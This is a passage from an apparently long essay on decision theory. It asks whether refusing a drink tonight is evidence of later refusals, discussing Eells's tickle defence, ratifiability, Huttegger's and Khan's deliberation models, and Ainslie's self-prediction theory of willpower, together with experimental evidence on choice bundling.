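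These results are hard to apply to D_n. The experimenters randomly assigned people to do, recall or imagine the good act, so that the groups would not differ in character. They were therefore estimating E_n, the effect of the first act on the later one. D_n also includes what tonight's refusal reveals about the drinker's character, so, as with the depletion of willpower, it could be positive even if E_n is negative. Most of the experiments also involved two different kinds of behaviour on a single occasion, and few people would regard an ordinary drink as immoral.

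### Which later choices count?

The sum of D_n × G_n runs over later occasions, but it isn't obvious which occasions to include. Tonight might count as a Tuesday, a birthday, a party, or the end of a bad week. Refusing a drink at a party could be good evidence that the drinker will refuse at other parties, but little evidence about quiet evenings at home. It could also be evidence that the drinker will go to the gym or stick to a budget.

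In principle, EDT includes every later choice she cares about, each with its own D and G. She doesn't have to decide whether two choices are of the same kind. Suppose she is at a party and expects ten more this year, along with 350 ordinary nights. Refusing now raises her chance of refusing by 0.08 at each of the other parties and by 0.001 on each ordinary night. The parties contribute 0.8 and the ordinary nights 0.35, so together they pass the threshold of 1, although neither group would alone.

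The right probabilities are hard to find. To judge how strongly tonight's choice predicts another, she has to look at how similar choices have been correlated in the past, but which choices count as similar depends on how she describes tonight, and she can describe it in many ways. This is the reference class problem, which arises whenever someone estimates a probability from frequencies. If she groups tonight with all her other nights, she has plenty of data, but much of it may be irrelevant, and if she groups it only with parties on rainy birthdays, she has almost no data.

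A tempted person also has a motive to describe her choice narrowly. If tonight is a special occasion, drinking tonight is no sign that she will drink on ordinary nights, and EDT lets her drink. Sometimes this reasoning is sound, since people who drink only at weddings drink very little. But if she finds something special about most nights, her willingness to make an exception tonight is evidence that she will make exceptions on later nights too, and she ignores that evidence if she considers only the occasion.

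### Estimating the dependence from data

The drinker could keep a diary and compare how often she refuses on the night after a refusal with how often she refuses on the night after a drink. The difference is an estimate of p − q. She could do the same for nights two days apart, three days apart and so on, to see how quickly the dependence fades. Even after 100 nights, the standard error of the first estimate would be about 0.1, so an estimate of 0.4 wouldn't clearly rule out a true value above the threshold of ½.

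She would also need to account for the day of the week. In *When the Good Outweighs the Bad*, a diary study of 84 young adults, 76% of drinking episodes fell on the weekend. Someone who drinks every Friday and Saturday and never on other nights will refuse the night after four out of five refusals and the night after one out of two drinks, which looks like a dependence of 0.3. But this person knows what day it is, and given the day, tonight's choice provides no further evidence about tomorrow's.

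Data about other people raise a different problem, because choices can be correlated across a population without being correlated within any one person. Suppose that half of all drinkers refuse on 90% of nights and the other half on 10%, and that each person's choice on one night is independent of their choice on the next. Across the population, people who refuse tonight will refuse tomorrow with probability 0.82, and people who drink tonight will do so with probability 0.18. The difference is 0.64, although it is zero for each individual.

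In real data, too, two variables can be related differently across people than within one person. In *Day-to-day association between alcohol use and physical activity in university students*, Graupensperger and Evans (2018) collected daily reports from 57 students. Students who usually drank more were no less active than the others, but the same student tended to be less active on days when he or she drank more, which comparing students only with one another would not have shown.

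Data about other people can still be relevant to the drinker. D_n measures her own confidence, so if she has no idea which half of the population she belongs to, 0.64 is the right figure. Her record then changes it quickly. It falls to 0.39 after one refusal and to 0.08 after two in a row, because she is now almost sure that she usually refuses. If she refuses once and then drinks once, it returns to 0.64. So the earlier result that good, bad and mixed records weaken the evidence equally depends on the Beta prior.

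She therefore needs both kinds of data. She can use the spread of habits across people to judge how unsure to be about her own propensity before she has much of a record. Long records from individuals can show whether one night's choice predicts the next even for someone whose general habits are well known. Such records are becoming available. *Temporal patterns of alcohol use in alcohol use disorder* followed people with the disorder for 12 months, and notes that researchers still know relatively little about how one person's drinking varies over long periods.

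Even a very long record of drinks and refusals would leave out the drinker's intentions, which she usually knows. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, participants reported how much they drank each day and, every eight days, whether they planned to limit their drinking. With data like these, researchers could compare nights on which people had the same stated intention. If a refusal still predicted later refusals, it would provide some evidence beyond the intention. If it didn't, the raw correlation, however strong, would be of no use to a drinker who already knew her intentions.

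## Does the evidence survive self-knowledge?

The drinker usually knows how much she wants tonight's drink. If, knowing this, she can learn nothing more about later nights from her choice, then an evidentialist has no more reason to refuse than a causalist has. In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT along these lines, hoping to show that it agrees with CDT about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. An evidentialist who wants to recommend refusing tonight's drink needs this defence to fail.

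### The tickle defence

Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem feels a tickle in her little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the opaque box. Once she knows whether she feels it, her choice gives her no further evidence about the money. In other words, the tickle screens off her act from the contents of the box. Real agents get no such tickle, but Eells argued that a rational agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires has the same effect. Philosophers call a full description of those beliefs and desires a metatickle.

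Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument step by step. Let C be the common cause of an act A and of some state S that the act is a sign of, and let T be the metatickle. Eells assumed that C can influence a rational agent's act only through her beliefs and desires. Given T, then, C makes no difference to the probability of the act:

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

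An agent who knows her own mind is certain of T, so for her P(A | C) = P(A | not C). Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so the act doesn't change her probability for C either. If the act was evidence about S only because it was evidence about C, it is now no evidence about S:

P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

For the drinker, C is a lasting trait, T includes tonight's craving, and S is a refusal on some later night. Imagine 1,000 people like her, half of them steady and half unsteady. Each night, a steady person has a mild craving with probability 0.9 and a strong one with probability 0.1. For an unsteady person, these probabilities are reversed. Both types refuse with probability 0.9 if the craving is mild and 0.1 if it is strong.

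| Craving tonight | Choice tonight | Steady people | Unsteady people | Chance of refusing on each later night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Refuse | 405 | 45 | 0.76 |
| Mild | Drink | 45 | 5 | 0.76 |
| Strong | Refuse | 5 | 45 | 0.24 |
| Strong | Drink | 45 | 405 | 0.24 |

If she doesn't take her craving into account, refusing is evidence that she is steady, because 410 of the 500 people who refuse are steady, compared with 90 of the 500 who drink. Her chance of refusing on a later night is about 0.70 if she refuses tonight and 0.30 if she drinks, which adds up to 2.9 extra refusals over seven nights. But if she feels a strong craving, only the bottom two rows apply to her, and one person in ten is steady in each. Every D_n is then zero, so EDT recommends drinking. The craving is evidence that she will drink on later nights, but she has that evidence whether she refuses or drinks tonight.

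### What the craving may leave out

In this example, steady and unsteady people with equally strong cravings are equally likely to refuse. Eells thought a rational agent would believe something like this about herself. Khan explains that such an agent expects her training and genetic make-up to keep her rational, so she doesn't expect the common cause to change how her beliefs and desires lead to a choice.

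That is plausible enough for a gene that makes people enjoy smoking, but much less so for self-control, since steady people may differ from unsteady ones mainly in how they respond to a strong craving. Suppose that when the craving is strong, steady people refuse half the time and unsteady people refuse only a tenth of the time. Among people with a strong craving, 25 of the 70 who refuse are now steady, compared with 25 of the 430 who drink. D_n is about 0.20 for each later night, which adds up to 1.4 extra refusals over seven nights. This is half as much evidence as before, but the total still exceeds the threshold of 1, so EDT recommends refusing even though she knows exactly how strong her craving is.

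David Lewis made a more general objection, which Huttegger quotes. Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But a partly rational agent can still face a Newcomb problem, either because something besides her beliefs and desires influences her choices or because she can't quite tell how strong they are. Huttegger replies that philosophers should compare decision theories at their best, and that CDT also makes demands that real people can't always meet. This seems fair for choosing between the theories, but it doesn't help the drinker, who wants advice for someone with her actual degree of self-knowledge. Ainslie reports from intensive interviews that people notice disappointingly little about how their own willpower works.

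She might also know everything she feels and still not know what she will decide. If the considerations on each side are closely balanced, the outcome of her deliberation will be news to her. She will probably weigh much the same considerations tomorrow, so tonight's outcome may be evidence about tomorrow's. Eells answered that a fully rational agent keeps deliberating. She notices which way she is leaning, recalculates accordingly, and continues until her inclinations and probabilities settle. By then she has already taken the news into account.

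### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard version of EDT, tried building this idea into the theory. He proposed that an agent should choose for the person she expects to be once she has chosen. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, states the proposal precisely. Write a* for a final decision to do a. An act a is ratifiable if, on the supposition of a*, actually doing a has at least as high an expected value as doing anything else:

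V(a | a*) ≥ V(b | a*) for every alternative b

This requires distinguishing between deciding on an act and performing it. In Jeffrey's example, two prisoners each get four years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. Each expects the other to make the same choice, so EDT recommends silence. But suppose a prisoner has made a final decision to stay silent. She is now almost sure that the other will stay silent too, and whether she carries out her decision gives her no further evidence about that. Confessing would spare her a year, so silence isn't ratifiable. Confessing is ratifiable because, after deciding to confess, she expects the other to confess too, and four years is better than ten.

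The drinker's case works the same way if her decision gives her all the evidence that her act would. Even after deciding to refuse, she would do better by 0.25 if she drank, so only drinking is ratifiable.

Jeffrey later gave up the proposal because of a variant that Bas van Fraassen suggested, in which whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision would probably affect the other in the same way. Each prisoner's act then remains evidence about the other's even after the decision, and silence is ratifiable. Sobel finds this variant possible but hard to believe. A stroke or a dose of truth serum might stop a prisoner from carrying out a decision, but there is no obvious reason why it would happen to both prisoners or neither.

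It is much easier to believe that the evidence survives self-knowledge when the choices are made by one person on two nights. Someone who firmly decides to refuse a drink and then finds herself drinking has learned that her decisions don't hold, which is evidence that tomorrow's won't either. If drinking after such a decision would be a sign of more than one extra drink later, refusing is ratifiable. Drinking may be ratifiable too, since a refusal after a decision to drink might only mean that the bar had closed.

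Sobel's own objection applies even where screening off succeeds completely. In the Popcorn Problem, someone at the cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that a subliminal signal flashes on the screen when and only when there is popcorn, and that he would go to the lobby only under its influence. Going would therefore be a sign that there is popcorn, so EDT recommends going. As he becomes surer that he will go, he also becomes surer that there is popcorn. By the end, going or staying makes no difference to his confidence, but only because he is already convinced. Given his original belief, CDT recommends staying.

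Removing the correlation isn't always enough to make the theories agree. It is enough in Newcomb's problem and in the nightly-drink case because two-boxing and drinking tonight dominate the alternatives. If the benefit came only from an unbroken run of refusals, drinking tonight would no longer dominate, and the drinker could talk herself into expecting such a run, much as Sobel's cinemagoer talks himself into expecting popcorn.

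### Deliberating until the correlation disappears

Brian Skyrms was the first to model this kind of deliberation in detail. As Huttegger describes it, the agent assigns a probability to each act she might choose, and raises the probability of whichever act currently has the higher expected value. If the evidential connection between her act and the box's contents stayed fixed, she would almost always end up one-boxing, but Skyrms assumed that the connection weakens as she becomes certain of either act. An agent who starts undecided then moves towards one-boxing, but just before she is certain of it, the connection has become so weak that the two acts have equal expected value. She stops there, nearly sure that she will one-box but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". An agent who starts nearly certain of two-boxing ends up two-boxing.

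Eells replied that an agent who feels some urgency to act will avoid getting stuck. Huttegger objects that this urgency isn't part of the preferences EDT works with, and that Eells was therefore proposing a new theory.

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for the acts but changes the assumption about the evidence. As the agent deliberates, her probability for the million given one-boxing and her probability for it given two-boxing move towards each other, however sure she is about what she will do. She keeps examining her attitudes even when the two acts are tied, and once the correlation has gone it doesn't return. She may lean towards one-boxing at first, but from almost any starting point she eventually becomes certain that she will two-box.

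A similar process could change the drinker's mind. Suppose that D_n starts at 0.4 for each of seven later nights and falls as she thinks about her craving and her reasons. At first she leans towards refusing. When D_n drops to 1/7, or about 0.14, the two acts are equally good, and below that she leans towards drinking. Huttegger notes that an agent can change her mind before the correlation disappears entirely. With the usual prizes in Newcomb's problem, the two conditional probabilities have to come within 0.001 of each other for this to happen. The drinker needs much less self-knowledge to change hers. But if she has to order before D_n falls to 1/7, she may well refuse.

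The result depends on deliberation giving her the information she needs, and Huttegger accepts that it sometimes won't. Deliberation can cycle without reaching a decision, or the agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can find out by reflection. He says an agent acts with integrity if she bases her choice purely on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses. If she believes that hidden factors also influence her, her act can remain evidence of the prediction, and EDT may still recommend one-boxing. In Huttegger's view, such an agent is partly an observer of herself and doesn't expect to be fully effective as an agent.

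Whether a tempted drinker has integrity in this sense depends on what temptation is. If her preferences reverse when the drink is near, she can drink with complete integrity, and the only fact hidden from her may be how heavily she discounts the future, which she could perhaps discover by reflection. If she drinks against her own judgement, something besides her beliefs, desires and decision rule influences her choice, and she can learn from her choice how strong that influence is. Ahmed's argument for resisting assumes that her preferences reverse, but the tickle defence is more likely to fail if she drinks against her own judgement.

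### Unstable decisions

Khan applied Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus, a problem in which each option looks worse as soon as the agent leans towards it. Tereza is in Damascus, and Death has told her that he is coming for her tomorrow. He is very good at predicting where she will be, and he has already written down whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo. Surviving adds 10 to her utility, and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1. If she expects to stay, she should expect Death in Damascus and wish to flee, and if she expects to flee, she should wish to stay.

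Let x be her probability that Death will be in Aleppo if she stays, and y her probability that he will be there if she flees. Then

V(stay) = 10x

V(flee) = 9(1 − y) − y = 9 − 10y

The two are equal when x + y = 0.9. If the sum is higher she should stay, and if it is lower she should flee. Khan argues that deliberation would most plausibly move x and y towards each other by equal amounts, since Tereza has no reason to trust one more than the other. This leaves their sum unchanged, so the starting sum determines whether she ends up staying or fleeing. If she thinks Death is right 99% of the time wherever she goes, x is 0.01 and y is 0.99. The sum is 1, and she ends up certain to stay. With a starting sum below 0.9, she would end up certain to flee.

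With the same 99% reliability, one deliberative version of CDT recommends fleeing with probability 0.474. Huttegger's evidentialist would reach that figure only if she started with exactly the right probabilities, or if x and y changed at just the right speeds along some other path. Khan concludes that any agreement here looks forced. Newcomb's problem is different because the difference between the two conditional probabilities determines which act is better, and deliberation reduces that difference.

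The nightly-drink case resembles Newcomb's problem in this respect, but a small change makes it unstable. Suppose the drinker wants exactly one drink this weekend and thinks she will probably do the same on Saturday as on Friday. If she leans towards drinking on Friday, she expects to drink on Saturday too, so she would rather refuse now. If she leans towards refusing, she expects to refuse on Saturday too, so she would rather drink now. Self-knowledge may remove the correlation without leading her to the choice a causalist would recommend.

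### When she is certain what she will do

If deliberation ends in certainty, EDT runs into a technical difficulty. The usual definition of conditional probability is

P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a)

If the drinker is certain that she will drink, her probability of refusing is 0 and P(o | refuse) is 0 divided by 0, so she can no longer calculate V(refuse) or say that drinking is better than refusing. Sobel's definition of ratifiability has the same limit, since it applies only to acts that the agent has a nonzero probability of deciding on.

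Huttegger deals with this by continuity, setting the conditional probabilities at zero to the values they approach as the probability of the act shrinks to zero. This makes the model work, but the values then depend on how the agent thinks the unlikely act would come about. Suppose she gives refusing a chance of one in a million. If she would refuse only because the bar had run out of drink, refusing tells her nothing about tomorrow. If she would refuse only because she was much steadier than she had realised, refusing is excellent news. And if she would refuse only because she had fallen ill, V(refuse) includes the badness of being ill. Making the probability smaller doesn't help her choose between these explanations.

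The same difficulty affects a drinker who has accepted the evidential argument for refusing. If she is certain that the argument will persuade her every night, she expects to refuse on all later nights, so she has an evidential reason to refuse tonight only if drinking would be a sign that she will drink later. It would be a very bad sign if she could drink only because the argument had stopped persuading her, but no sign if she could drink only because somebody had spiked her lemonade. EDT's recommendation therefore depends on a judgement about an act that she is sure she won't perform. This is a reason to apply the argument only to people who have some doubt about what they will do, which probably includes most people facing a strong temptation.

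### Should agents treat their choices as independent of the past?

Some philosophers think the evidence should disappear for a more basic reason, even if the agent doesn't know her own motives. Frank Ramsey wrote that our present volitions are, for us, irrelevant to past events. Other people, and the agent herself later on, can treat her act as a sign of the past, but while she is choosing, it affects only the probability of the future.

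If the drinker treats tonight's choice as irrelevant to the past, she must also treat it as irrelevant to the trait she already has. This changes her evidence about later choices, even though they are in the future, because refusing tonight can then make later refusals more likely only through its effects. EDT would have to use E_n in place of D_n, and it would agree with CDT even if she did not examine her cravings.

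Ahmed considers several arguments for such a requirement in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* and rejects them all. Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* describes the one Ahmed thinks is best. According to this argument, when someone is deliberating, asking what she will do amounts to asking what she should do. A gambling addict may know that she has often given in before. This is evidence that she will gamble again, but it gives her no reason to. If the past is irrelevant to what she should do, it must also be irrelevant to what she will do.

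Ahmed replies that "I will gamble" can express either a prediction or an intention. The agent's record may be irrelevant to what she should intend, but it is still relevant to what she should predict. Schwarz is unsure about this reply but thinks that the argument fails anyway. When the agent starts deliberating, her expectations about what she will do depend on her past, and they can differ from her view of what she should do. They can still differ when she finishes deliberating, if she doubts that she is rational. Schwarz adds that decision theory needs only a connection between her act and hypotheses about the past. For example, the hypothesis that a predictor foresaw one-boxing makes one-boxing more likely without giving anyone a reason to one-box.

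Ahmed also argues that treating agents as having a special perspective on their own acts can lose them money. In a case that Schwarz calls Psycho Insurance, an agent can press a button. Pressing it costs her $1 if a reliable predictor predicted that she would press it, and wins her $1 if the predictor predicted that she wouldn't. Afterwards she can bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. If she presses and then bets, she loses $0.50 either way. Ahmed argues that CDT recommends this if she thinks the predictor more likely than not predicted that she would press.

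Schwarz replies that a causalist shouldn't hold that belief fixed while she deliberates. As she becomes convinced that not pressing is best, she should also become convinced that the predictor foresaw this. She then doesn't press the button, takes the bet and expects to win $0.50. Schwarz's causalist avoids the sure loss by treating her own inclinations as evidence about the past. Schwarz agrees with Ahmed that the independence requirement is implausible and unmotivated, which suggests that a causalist can reject it.

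Without the requirement, the drinker can treat tonight's choice as evidence about her trait if she doesn't already know what it would reveal. An observer would treat it that way, and so would she tomorrow morning. If she knows tonight that she will draw this conclusion tomorrow, it would be odd to ignore it when she predicts what will follow each choice. A causalist can agree with her prediction but deny that it should guide her choice.

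### Refusing for the sake of the evidence

Suppose tonight's choice is still evidence, and she refuses for that reason. Her motive might then spoil the evidence, as in the cold-water experiment that Holton mentions.

Ainslie replies that an act done for its diagnostic value may still be diagnostic. His example is the Calvinist doctrine that God has already decided who is saved, so good works can be a sign of salvation but not a cause of it. Critics regard doing good for the sake of that sign as self-deception. But if the ability to do good for any reason is a sign of being saved, someone who does good in order to see the sign has still shown it. Ainslie thinks the ability to keep up an expectation of salvation might be what distinguishes the saved. He compares this to alcoholics who take admitting their helplessness as a sign that a higher power will grant them sobriety.

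Whether this works for the drinker depends on how reliably the motive produces refusals and whether she will still have it on later nights. If wanting good evidence made steady and unsteady people equally likely to refuse, her refusal would not be evidence about her type. But suppose that with this motive, steady people with strong cravings refuse half the time and unsteady people a tenth of the time, as in the earlier example. Then her refusal is still evidence that she is steady and, if the motive recurs, that she will refuse on later nights too.

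She can know before she chooses that she wants good evidence. If she does know, she can't learn it from refusing, just as she can't learn about a craving she already feels. But she may not know whether this motive is strong enough to overcome the craving, and she can find that out only by seeing what she does.

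## Do people treat present choices as evidence of later ones?

George Ainslie's theory of willpower is that people resist temptation largely by predicting their own behavior. Someone who faces a temptation treats her choice as a test case for how she will choose whenever she faces a similar one. In *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure* (2009), Ainslie gives the example of a dieter and a piece of chocolate. One piece won't detectably change her weight, but if she eats it, she loses her expectation that she will stick to her diet, and with it whatever she hoped to gain from dieting.

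This can work even if she hasn't made a resolution. In Picoeconomics, an online overview of his research, Ainslie notes that someone may go to the gym only if she expects to keep going, and she will keep expecting that only if she sees herself go. If she does adopt a rule, a clear line between keeping it and breaking it helps. A smoker who allows herself a few cigarettes can always propose one more, but she would have trouble passing one off as an exception if her rule were to smoke none.

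Ainslie divides the theory into two claims. The first is that people choose larger, later rewards more often when they choose for a whole series of occasions at once. The second is that seeing the current choice as a sign of later ones is enough to join these choices into a series, even when the person can still choose differently each time.

The nightly drinker shows why Ainslie needs both. If she could only drink on all eight nights or refuse on all eight, she would refuse. But she would most like to drink tonight and refuse on the other seven. If somebody made her choose once for all eight nights, she would lose that option. If she chooses one night at a time, she needs a reason to doubt that she can have it in order to refuse tonight. On Ainslie's theory, the reason is that drinking tonight would be a sign that she will drink on the other nights too.

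### Choosing for a whole series

Under hyperbolic discounting, an amount A after a delay D has a present value of A / (1 + kD), where k measures how impatient the person is. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, work through an example with D in days and k = 0.003. Someone who can have $500 now or $1,000 in a year will take the $500, because the $1,000 is worth only $477 to her now. Suppose instead that a single choice settles three payments, a year apart:

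| | First payment | Second payment | Third payment | Total present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 now, in one year and in two years | $500.00 | $238.66 | $156.74 | $895.40 |
| $1,000 in one, two and three years | $477.33 | $313.48 | $233.37 | $1,024.18 |

She now prefers the larger payments, though she is no more patient than before. An extra year's wait matters less to her when both payments are far away, so she values the larger payment more than the smaller one in the second and third pairs. An exponential discounter would not change her mind. If she valued the larger payment at 95% of the smaller one in the first pair, she would do so in every pair, so the larger payments together would also be worth 95% of the smaller ones. The half-weight rule also predicts a change of preference, as in the example of the drinker's eight nights, so we can't use this effect to decide which of the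 two curves is right.

In 2001, the psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested the prediction on students, who chose for each of five weeks between a smaller reward immediately and a larger one a week later. According to *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a 2019 systematic review, 72 students took part in the experiment with money and 38 in the one with pizza. Students who had to choose for all five weeks at once picked the larger reward substantially more often than when they chose week by week, and Ainslie reports that the effect was greater for pizza.

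In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) found the same effect in eight rats. One lever gave 25 to 150 microlitres of sugar water at once, and the other always gave 150 microlitres after three seconds. In some sessions each press produced one delivery, and in others it produced three in a row. When the immediate reward was between 50 and 100 microlitres, so that neither lever was an overwhelming favourite, the rats chose the delayed reward considerably more often if each press produced three deliveries. The researchers ran the comparison twice, with the sessions in opposite orders. If the number of deliveries per press made no difference, results this strong would occur less than 0.1% of the time in the first comparison and 3% in the second.

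Rats don't follow an experimenter's hints or have cultural ideas about patience, so the effect seems to come from how animals discount rewards. In people, it could also have come from the larger total, because five payments add up to more than one and people discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Stein and Madden therefore kept the totals at $500 and $1,000 and split them into three or nine instalments. Their 252 online participants were willing to wait longer when the money came in instalments, and longest when there were nine, though the money was hypothetical.

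*Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* also lists a conflicting result, in which 54 adults discounted a sequence of large rewards more steeply than a single large one. But most of the evidence supports Ainslie's claim, and it covers losses as well as gains. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* reports a 2022 experiment with 302 cigarette smokers in which bundling had a larger effect on losses. This matters for the drinker because the harm she may suffer tomorrow is a loss.

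In all these experiments, though, the researchers arranged for one choice to settle several outcomes. A rat's single lever press causes all three deliveries, so a causalist would count all three as well. The results show that people would resist more often if they had to choose for the whole series, but they don't show that people treat tonight's choice as evidence of later ones.

### Do preferences reverse as a reward comes closer?

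On Ainslie's theory, people have a reason to bundle their choices only if they would otherwise change their minds as temptations approach. *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (Ainslie 2012) cites many experiments in which preferences shift this way. Pigeons that prefer a small amount of food now to a larger amount four seconds later switch to the larger amount if both are further off. People who prefer $50 in one year to $100 in three years often prefer $100 in six years to $50 in four.

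In the experiments with money, people typically compared near and distant pairs of payments in a single sitting. To show that someone changes her mind, a researcher has to wait and ask her again about the same two payments. Daniel Read and colleagues did this in the Cincinnati study. Some participants changed their minds, but they were as likely to switch to the larger, later sum as to the smaller, sooner one. One possible explanation is that people's patience fluctuates. In the economics dissertation *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, Wiegand measured the same people's discounting repeatedly and found that it varied systematically over fairly short periods. If so, a single measurement is weaker evidence about a person than researchers have tended to assume.

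There is also evidence that exponential curves describe the financial choices of about half of adults better than hyperbolic curves do. Ainslie replies that everyone starts out discounting hyperbolically, and that adults come closer to exponential discounting by bundling their choices and by dealing with other people who would exploit their inconsistency. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test with adults, because it can explain preference reversals as hyperbolic discounting and stable preferences as learned self-control. Experiments with animals avoid this problem, but animals presumably don't reason about what their choices indicate.

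It is also unclear whether the usual tasks measure self-control. Many researchers treat choosing a tempting food over a more useful one as a failure of self-control, but most consumers surveyed by Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) did not. They thought self-control had failed when someone broke a long-term goal and could expect to regret it. By that standard, a student who takes pizza today rather than more pizza next week may be hungry rather than lacking self-control. The drinker is a better example because tonight she wants to avoid drinking tomorrow, but few of the experiments establish that their participants have a similar conflict.

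### Can a suggestion join separate choices together?

Kirby and Guastello also tested something closer to Ainslie's claim about self-prediction. Some students chose separately each week and were free to choose differently each time, but the researchers suggested that their current choice might indicate how they would choose in later weeks. Ainslie says the suggestion moderately increased their preference for the larger reward. The 2019 review leaves some doubt about how general the effect was. Its text reports an effect in both experiments, but its table of results shows one for food and none for money.

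Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling* (2011), repeated the comparison with 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers at the University of Cape Town. The participants made four choices between sums of money, two weeks apart. One group chose separately each time. The researchers suggested to a second group that they consider each choice as part of the series, and for a third group the first choice determined all four. Smokers chose the larger sum more often when the researchers either suggested or imposed the series. Non-smokers did not in either case. The researchers had expected non-smokers to benefit less, on the theory that non-smokers already think about such choices as a series.

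The review also differs here, listing an effect for smokers only when the first choice was binding. The 30 smokers were divided among three groups, so a few people's choices could make a large difference to the results. Establishing how well the suggestion works would require a much bigger experiment.

Even a reliable effect might not show that people treat the current choice as evidence. The suggestion might just remind them that there are later weeks to think about, or hint at which answer the experimenter would like. A more direct test would be to ask people, before they choose, how likely they are to wait next week if they wait today, and how likely if they don't. The difference between the two answers would be each person's estimate of D_1. If Ainslie is right, then among otherwise similar people, those with higher estimates should be more willing to wait.

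The economists Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann came fairly close to testing this. They gave about 200 adults a long, boring task on two occasions a week apart, and asked them beforehand how much of it they would do. After the first occasion, people revised their predictions for the second about as much as they should have. Before the first occasion, though, they had underestimated how much they would learn from their own behaviour. This is a problem for a theory on which people resist because of what they would learn from giving in, since they have to anticipate that lesson before they choose. But nobody had asked the participants to resist anything, and they may not have thought of the task as a test of willpower.

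Ainslie found something similar when he interviewed people who were trying to break a bad habit. He asked whether backsliding today would make it harder to avoid tomorrow, and they were almost as likely to say no as yes. Ainslie blames poor self-observation, but many of them may not resist in the way he describes. His question was also about what a lapse causes, so someone could answer no and still regard a lapse as evidence that they will lapse again.

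People seem to draw conclusions from a lapse. Psychologists who study relapse use the term "abstinence violation effect" for the sudden loss of confidence that often follows one. In one experiment, alcoholics craved alcohol when they believed they had drunk it, whether or not they had. This suggests that how people interpret a lapse can matter more than its chemical effects, at least in the short run. But this is evidence about what people infer after giving in, and it doesn't show whether they make similar inferences beforehand, when they are deciding whether to drink.

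Seeing a choice as one of a series can even weaken self-control. Some psychologists have proposed that a person choosing between a tasty breakfast and a healthy one is more likely to pick the tasty one if she sees the choice as the first of several. She can tell herself that she will have the healthy breakfast tomorrow. Her plan is like the drinker's favourite option, which is to drink tonight and refuse on the other nights. Seeing the choice as part of a series doesn't rule this plan out unless she also thinks that today's choice predicts tomorrow's.

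### Borrowing evidence from games between people

Ainslie compares a person's successive choices to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which resisting is cooperation with her later selves and giving in is defection. *The fragility of cooperation* (Monterosso, Ainslie and colleagues, 2002) studied how a single defection affects such a game between real pairs of players. On each round, a player could take 100 points for herself or give 70 points to each player. They got 140 points each per round if both shared, but only 100 each if neither did.

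Forty-five pairs played for a median of 1,807 rounds. Once a pair had settled into steady cooperation or steady defection, the researchers gave both players false reports that the other had switched. Cooperation was more common than defection but much easier to disrupt. Defecting players returned to their old pattern after a single report of defection, even when it followed four false reports of cooperation. Cooperating players were still affected by a single false report of defection seven reassuring rounds later.

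If people trust themselves in the same way, one drink lowers a drinker's expectation of refusing later drinks more than one refusal raises it. This fits what many people say about bad habits, but not the constant-propensity model, in which a drink after 30 refusals changes the prediction as much as a refusal after 30 drinks.

That is a big assumption, however. A player who sees her partner defect may want to punish him, or may stop cooperating to protect herself. The drinker can't punish the person who drank last night, and she knows much more about that person's motives than players know about each other's. Ainslie has also tried a game with lecture audiences. Each person plays only once, so retaliation would be pointless. Each player in turn can take a dollar or have Ainslie give everyone in the room a dime, and later players can see what earlier ones did. But people often told him afterwards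 that the social situation had affected their choices, and he expects further such research to be noisy and expensive.

Ainslie calls the experimental evidence for self-prediction suggestive and thinks it can improve only so much. In his theory, what a person expects to do later affects what she does now, which changes what she expects to do later. If an experimenter rewards her for waiting, she has an outside reason to wait and no longer relies on her own predictions. Brain imaging can show which regions are active when she resists, but not whether she is thinking of the choice as a precedent. He concludes that this part of the theory "does not lend itself to experimental test". That seems too pessimistic about asking people for their conditional predictions, which wouldn't require a new incentive, although the question might change how they think about the choice.

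### What the angel's message takes away

Ainslie therefore relies heavily on thought experiments, including the one about the smoker and the angel, which he calls Monterosso's problem. His audiences saw no reason for her to turn down today's cigarette once it was settled whether she would smoke later. Ainslie argues that if today's choice had no motivational connection with later ones, learning about the later ones shouldn't affect her reasons for refusing today's cigarette. He also argues that the cigarette's physical effects on later choices can't explain why it matters, so it must matter as a precedent.

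This last inference is hard to accept. In real life, smoking a cigarette today might make smoking tomorrow more likely by sustaining a craving for nicotine. But if the angel guarantees that the smoker will never smoke again, whatever she does now, she needn't worry about the craving leading to more cigarettes either. The guarantee rules out any physical or psychological influence of today's choice on later ones, as well as any evidence that choice could give about them. In terms of the drinker's calculation, D_n and E_n both fall to zero.

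A different message would separate E_n from D_n. Suppose the angel tells the smoker that today's cigarette will have no effect on whether she smokes later, but that most people who smoke at this point in an attempt to quit go back to smoking, and most who refuse don't. E_n is now zero, but D_n may still be large. If people still thought she had a reason to refuse, they would be giving weight to evidence as such. If they thought she might as well smoke, that would suggest the original answers depended on a belief that today's choice influences later ones.

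Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Ainslie warns that a thought experiment can mislead if it departs too far from the experiences that formed our intuitions, or if its author confuses an intuition with an interpretation of it. He thinks Monterosso's problem adds only one unfamiliar element, certainty about the future. But nobody has experience of knowing that she will never smoke again whatever she does today. The intuition is only that she might as well smoke, and the conclusion about precedent is an interpretation of it.

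### Acting for the sake of a sign

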